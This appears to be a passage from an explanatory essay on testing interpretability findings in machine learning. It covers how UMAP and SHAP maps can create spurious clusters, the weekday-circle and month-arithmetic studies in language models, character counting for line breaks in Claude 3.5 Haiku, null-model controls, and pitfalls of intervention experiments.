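The model can also create gaps that the data doesn't have. Suppose one feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a decision tree outputs 1 when it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The SHAP value is −0.5 for half the cases and +0.5 for the rest, which produces two perfectly tight clusters even though the feature has no gap.

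This may explain a finding in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), which used data from Alzheimer's research. Of the three models tested, XGBoost had SHAP values that formed the finest clusters. When the researchers coloured a neural network's SHAP values by XGBoost cluster, patients from the same cluster mostly stayed together, but the gaps between clusters disappeared. The patients were the same, so at least some of the separation came from the choice of model.

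For the film-review probe, a map of SHAP values might not be clearer than a map of the embeddings. Each SHAP value is a dimension's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so switching to SHAP values stretches or shrinks each axis of the embedding space. If the probe put all its weight on one dimension, the map would sort the reviews by the probe's score. If all 384 weights had the same size, every distance would change by the same factor and UMAP would build the same graph as it does from the embeddings. Rotating the embeddings can turn either case into the other.

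### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

After finding clusters, researchers usually want to know which features distinguish them. *Combined Artificial Intelligence Approaches Analyzing 1000 Conservative Patients with Back Pain* follows a common procedure. It maps the patients with UMAP, finds three clusters with HDBSCAN, trains a neural network to predict each patient's cluster, and uses SHAP to find the most important features. *Exploring metabolic anomalies in COVID-19 and post-COVID-19* similarly takes clusters from a map of SHAP values and trains a second model to find the metabolites that separate them.

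This is a reasonable way to describe clusters. But using the differences as evidence that the clusters are real is circular, because the clustering program is designed to form groups that differ.

Dividing people into groups on a map can produce statistically significant differences in their features even when the data are pure noise. Suppose 200 people have ten independent features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. There are no real groups, but the map, or a person drawing on it, splits the people in half along a direction that mixes all ten features equally. The averages of the two halves then differ by about 1.6 along that direction, and by 1.6/√10, or about 0.5, in each feature. The standard error of each difference is about 0.14, so a typical feature differs by 3.7 standard errors, and an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.0003.

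SHAP would find "important" features here too, because a classifier can easily learn which side of the cut a person is on. The obvious remedy is to test the clusters on new people, but this works only if the test uses information that played no part in assigning them:

| Test on the noise | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Compare the features of the original 200 people | A typical feature differs by 3.7 standard errors |
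| Assign 200 new people by the same cut and compare their features | The same |
| Train a classifier on the original people and predict the side of the cut for new ones | Over 90% correct |
| Assign new people by the same cut and compare an unrelated outcome | No difference beyond chance |

Only comparing outcomes exposes the noise. The halves have to differ in the other tests, because the features still determine who belongs to which half.

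*Machine learning of COVID-19 clinical data identifies population structures with therapeutic potential* is a good example of testing clusters against an outcome, in this case death. It uses UMAP and a clustering model to divide 6,099 hospital patients into 29 clusters, based on 28 demographic and laboratory variables. Death rates differed markedly between the clusters, which also predicted deaths in two separate groups of 996 and 1,011 patients.

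Those results show that the clusters carry information about the risk of death, but not that there are 29 kinds of patient. If risk rises smoothly with age, for example, death rates would also differ between arbitrary age bands in every new sample. A comparison with a model that predicts death directly from the 28 variables would show whether the clusters add anything.

Other checks test whether the groups are more than slices of a continuum. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes linking migraine features*, a study of women with migraine, grouped patients by their SHAP values and repeated the clustering on 1,000 resamples. It also reclustered the patients within a narrow age band to see whether the groups merely reflected age. One can also run the whole procedure on artificial data with the same averages and correlations but no groups. For a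 map of SHAP values, one can shuffle the outcome labels, retrain the model, compute new SHAP values and redraw the map. If the clusters look just as distinct, the original ones are weak evidence of distinct groups.

These comparisons with artificial data must also repeat any choices made by eye. *Predicting mortality dynamics in cancer patients*, for instance, chose UMAP's settings partly by how well they separated the data. Someone who tries ten settings on the real data and keeps the clearest map must do the same with the artificial data.

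Each film's release year would be a better test of clusters of film reviews than the words in the reviews, provided that the reviews don't mention the year. The words would not be an independent test, because the model computed the embeddings from them.

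## Does the model use the structure these tools show?

Vectors can form clear clusters that the model doesn't use, and the model can depend on a difference that forms no cluster. Suppose a layer produces vectors with two coordinates. The first is always −5 or +5, which splits the vectors into two clusters, and the second varies evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 10, then adds the results.

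A map of these vectors would show two distant clusters, but the output would depend only on where a point lies within its cluster. Setting the first coordinate to 0 would erase the clusters without changing any output, while setting the second to 0 would keep the clusters but make every output the same. The vectors alone are not enough to work this out, because the multipliers, 0 for the first coordinate and 10 for the second, are in the next layer.

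### Maps of language models

Language model researchers usually use UMAP for an overview, as in the ICLR Blogposts maps that separate attention outputs from feed-forward outputs. PCA shows the same separation, but finding out whether later blocks treat the two groups differently requires an experiment on the model.

Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine specialists, all of whom had used methods such as t-SNE or UMAP to judge the overall structure of an embedding space. One, an industry researcher in signal processing, found t-SNE useful mainly when a model had "already learned what I wanted it to learn". With an unfamiliar embedding, the clusters tended to be mixtures, and the map didn't show what was in them.

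The best-tested shapes inside language models came from other tools, with researchers using sparse autoencoders to find them and PCA to draw them. PCA also makes it easier to intervene, because moving one unit to the right on a PCA plot corresponds to a known vector, which a researcher can add to the model's own vectors while it runs. The same move on a UMAP map has no particular vector. A researcher can still average the original vectors in each of two UMAP clusters and add the difference between the averages, but that tests the averages, not the layout of the map.

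### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. They expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a circle with several similar directions, so they grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Plots for other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

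To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them sums such as "Two days from Monday is". There are 49 such sums for days and 144 for months:

| Model | Weekday sums correct (of 49) | Month sums correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles and does no better than guessing, so a tidy circle is no sign that a model can do calendar arithmetic.

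For Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues intervened on the vectors at the word that names the day. They trained a linear probe to map the top five PCA components of these vectors to positions on a circle, with day number α at an angle of 2πα/7. They then moved the vector from one day's position to another's, say from Monday's to Thursday's, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. If the model reads the day from the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

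They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, averaged over 294 replacements for days and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector. It usually had more effect than replacing only the five PCA components. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for weekdays was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

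The circle from the autoencoder worked nearly as well, at −2.01, and transferred better to other layers. When Engels and colleagues applied the layer-8 circles to layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still gave −2.32, while the one fitted to the task prompts had almost no effect (0.03). This is good evidence that the circle wasn't an artifact of one fit.

The experiment shows that Mistral and Llama can use this circle to identify the day when nothing else at that word identifies it. Engels and colleagues go further and call the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That would mean the models do something like rotating the weekday circle by two places to get from Monday to Wednesday.

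### A circle at the input, ordinary addition inside

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for that rotation in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition instead. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They located the calculation with distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer as if one quantity, such as the month, had been swapped. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months at the prompt's last token with over 95% success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the sum had appeared. The calendar circle is present at the word "August" in every layer they examined, but they couldn't reliably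 find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already added the numbers.

Copying the layer-18 result from a month question into a plain addition prompt supports this account. After the copy, the model printed the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never printed a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, though both correspond to September. Even when the model answered a month question wrong, such as 20 months after October, the copied result gave the right sum (30) in 63% of interventions.

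Feucht and colleagues traced much of the computation to 28 units in that feed-forward network, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others cut it only to 86%.

The model does compute with circles, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, rather than 7 or 12. A plot of the weekday circle correctly shows the geometry of the input, but someone who relied on it alone would misunderstand the calculation. The two studies are compatible, since Engels and colleagues intervened where the model reads the day and Feucht and colleagues studied where it adds. But together they don't support calling circles with periods of 7 or 12 the "fundamental unit of computation", at least for this model and sums of this kind.

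### A ring or seven points?

People who see the seven days of the week plotted as points on a circle tend to imagine a continuous ring joining them, and Engels and colleagues found some support for one. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but with better controls the shifts meant much less. Clock times moved the vectors around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them by similar amounts.

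They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and shifted the vector for "Wednesday" before it predicted an hour. All the shifts they compared had the same length:

| Direction of the shift | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, halfway to the next or previous day | Under 2 minutes |
| A random direction at right angles to the ring | Under 2 minutes |
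| Off the ring, from "late" towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, from "early" towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

The model represents the time of day almost entirely along a direction outside the plane of the ring. The small shifts looked meaningful on a two-dimensional plot of that plane because the plot left out this direction.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the ring on ordinary web text, using 49,678 excerpts that ended in the name of a day. The vectors for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, so the days overlapped. Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When they swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters appeared. A map of the raw vectors could therefore mix the days even though their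 arrangement within each context was almost intact.

There is also evidence for a continuous ring. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that distances along such curves match distances between the model's output probabilities. Gupta and colleagues reply that the smooth match for weekdays appears only when the intervention happens close to the output. When they moved the vector around the ring at a steady speed in layer 2, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between.

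Seven separate states seem to describe the early layers better, but weekdays are an easy case for that view because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues say the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour.

### Counting characters

In the other well-tested case, the model seems to use the curve itself. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit.

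The researchers first examined a large dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, and found ten that responded to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. They then averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix.

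A linear probe had already predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985. That result fits a model that stores the count along a straight line, but it also fits one that stores it along a curve winding around a line, because a linear probe can recover the position in both cases.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues erased the main components of the averages (the count subspace) from an early layer, and compared the damage with that of erasing a random subspace of the same dimension. Erasing the count subspace greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise.

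The contrast with other tokens is more convincing than the comparison with a random subspace. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, six random dimensions hold on average only 0.15% of a vector's squared length, so erasing them would rarely do much harm. If the larger change had simply caused general damage, it should have made all kinds of prediction worse, but it mostly affected the prediction of line breaks.

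Their other test changed the count without erasing it. If *a* is the model's vector and μ<sub>c</sub> is the average vector for count *c*, they replaced *a* with

$$a-\mu_{\text{original}}+\mu_c$$

The test sentence had lines of about 50 characters, and its last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the count were 30, the word would fit. Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's internal count at the last two tokens in three early layers and found that altering the six-dimensional part alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

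They also found that certain attention heads (units that determine which earlier tokens to draw on) rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for line width. The rotation raises the best cosine similarity between the two curves from about 0.25 to close to 1. The curves are slightly offset, so the match is strongest when the count is just below the width, which signals to later layers that the line is nearly full. The model couldn't do this with a single straight direction, because a linear operation on it can only stretch or shrink it.

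The account also led to a new prediction. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the test sentence drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the model's prediction were mostly related to code.

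This is stronger evidence than the weekday experiments provide, because it covers how the shape arises, what the model does with it and how to make the process fail. But it concerns only one model and a task that the model does very well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) repeats the erasure test at layer 5 of another model. It found that a fixed helix fitted far worse when the range of counts extended from 20 to 300, explaining only 18% of the variance in the base model, so a shape found in one range can describe another poorly.

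### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Sceptics complain that interpretability methods produce plausible results too easily. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

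The paper also runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights, averages the token vectors, and tests whether each principal component in each layer correlates with sentiment. Some do at the usual 5% threshold, but about 30 in every 600 independent tests would pass by chance. The paper acknowledges that correcting for the number of tests removes this kind of error.

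A probe on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than guessing, probably because the network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors. The average over a sentence therefore keeps some information about its words, and a probe can learn which words go with which label. This information is real, but it doesn't come from training the network.

Methods other than probes have also produced plausible results on random networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, these include feature attribution (the family that includes SHAP), sparse autoencoders, and some methods based on interventions. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on many null models, which are versions of the network that lack the supposed mechanism, and comparing the real result with the range of results they give.

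The right null model depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while randomising a single block tests whether that block matters. A partly trained copy can show when a pattern appeared. A random rotation of the vectors tests whether a result depends on the model's own axes, so it is the right control for a claim about dimension 208.

Suppose the film-review probe scored 77% on all-minilm and an average of 69% on 20 randomised copies, with a maximum of 72%. The real score would beat all 20, which would happen by chance about once in 21 times if training made no difference. Only 8 of the 27 points above the 50% expected from guessing would be due to training, which a comparison with guessing alone would not show.

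### Meanings that change with the dataset

Naming a direction after the texts that happened to be in the sample can also be misleading. For example, a direction that responds to exclamation marks might look like enthusiasm in a set of film reviews and like anger in a set of customer complaints. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) for illusions in the apparent meaning of single neurons.

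Gurnee and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They found dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, but they couldn't tell how the features differed by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when they used artificial texts whose line widths they controlled.

### Exploration as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of exploratory tools can accept all this and reply that a map or a list of features is meant to suggest what to test. The line-break study supports them. Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and interventions, and made no progress. They didn't know that the model keeps line width separate from the character count, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They had also begun by probing for a single straight line. They learned what to look for, and where, by examining the features.

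This is a good argument for exploration but a weaker one for UMAP. The features that helped were directions in the model's own space, so the researchers could measure or intervene on them directly. With a UMAP map, they would first have had to check whether a cluster corresponded to anything in that space.

The reply also works only if the tests follow. The weekday circle passed several tests and still suggested the wrong calculation.

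### From a pattern to a tested claim

Each of these tests removes a different explanation for a pattern, so passing one is no substitute for another:

| Test | What a failure suggests | What remains open after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the pattern in the original space | The map created it | Whether it is more than chance |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis | The method finds such patterns with any labels | Whether training produced it |
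| Randomise the network and repeat | The pattern comes from the inputs or the architecture | Whether it holds for other texts |
| Use new texts and new kinds of prompt | The pattern belongs to the original sample | Whether the model uses it |
| Change the pattern inside the model | The output doesn't depend on it, or the model has a backup | How the model uses it |

Quick tests come first, such as checking distances between the original vectors, which takes seconds. A diagnostic such as the perturbation score from Liu and colleagues can help identify which dots to check.

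Shuffled-label and random-network controls are easy to confuse. The random BERT's probe would pass a shuffled-label test because the words in a review predict the review's label. Only the random-network comparison shows that training added nothing.

New data has to differ from the original data in a way that could disprove the claim. Gupta and colleagues found overlap between days in web text, which more sentences from the same template wouldn't have revealed. The test also shouldn't check clusters against the features that defined them, because that would be circular.

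An intervention needs its own controls. Gupta and colleagues used shifts of equal length in other directions, and Gurnee and colleagues checked predictions that shouldn't change. Without such controls, an effect may only mean that the intervention damaged the model.

### When interventions mislead

An intervention can miss something the model uses. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, and both equal 1. Erasing either one leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Large networks often have such backups. Engels and colleagues set the rest of the vector to its average partly for this reason, though this produces vectors that may never occur in normal use.

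An intervention can also produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this as a known problem with swapping subspaces. Suppose, for example, that a vector has two coordinates. The first is −1 for Monday and +1 for Tuesday, but later layers read only the second, which is 0 for both days.

Suppose we replace a Monday vector's value along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with Tuesday's. The Monday vector is (−1, 0), and its value along the diagonal is −0.71, while Tuesday's is +0.71. The swap therefore adds 1.41 times the direction and gives (0, 1). Changing the second coordinate from 0 to 1 changes the output, so the diagonal seems to carry information about the day to the output. In normal use, however, the first coordinate encodes the day but has no effect on the output, and the second coordinate, which does affect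 the output, stays at 0. Swapping each coordinate separately would expose the mistake.

The possibility that a swap works by an accidental route matters most for methods like distributed alignment search, which look for a subspace whose swap has the desired effect. Feucht and colleagues trained a set of probes only on plain addition, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence against an accidental route in their case, since one would be unlikely to work across all those tasks. However, they had to multiply the signal by ten, which they take as a sign that these features may not control the answer alone.

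Finally, a successful intervention can fit several explanations. Moving a point on the weekday circle changes the answer whether the model rotates the circle or converts the day to a number and adds. To decide between such explanations, researchers need a case where the explanations predict different results. Feucht and colleagues found that the model distinguished the sums 9 and 21, which a model that only rotated the circle of months would not need to do, since both sums fall on the same month.

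### Testing the film-review model

For the film reviews, all-minilm's output is the embedding itself, and the model does nothing further with it. So only a program that receives the embedding, such as a search engine that ranks reviews by cosine similarity, can use the structure in the last layer.

A program that searches the embeddings by cosine similarity might hardly use sentiment. The search depends on the same near neighbours as the tutorial's UMAP graph, and in the simplified model of the mixed map, sentiment had little effect on which reviews were near neighbours. Erasing the sentiment direction would therefore barely change the search results, even though a probe can predict sentiment from the same embeddings.

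Whether all-minilm itself uses sentiment depends on its inner layers. One could train a sentiment probe on the vectors after the third of its six layers, erase the probe's direction from every token, and run the remaining layers. If the model uses that direction, the final embeddings should move farther than they do when one erases another direction with equal variance. One would also train a new probe on the altered embeddings. If it still scored about 77% on new reviews, the later layers must be getting sentiment information from somewhere other than the erased direction.
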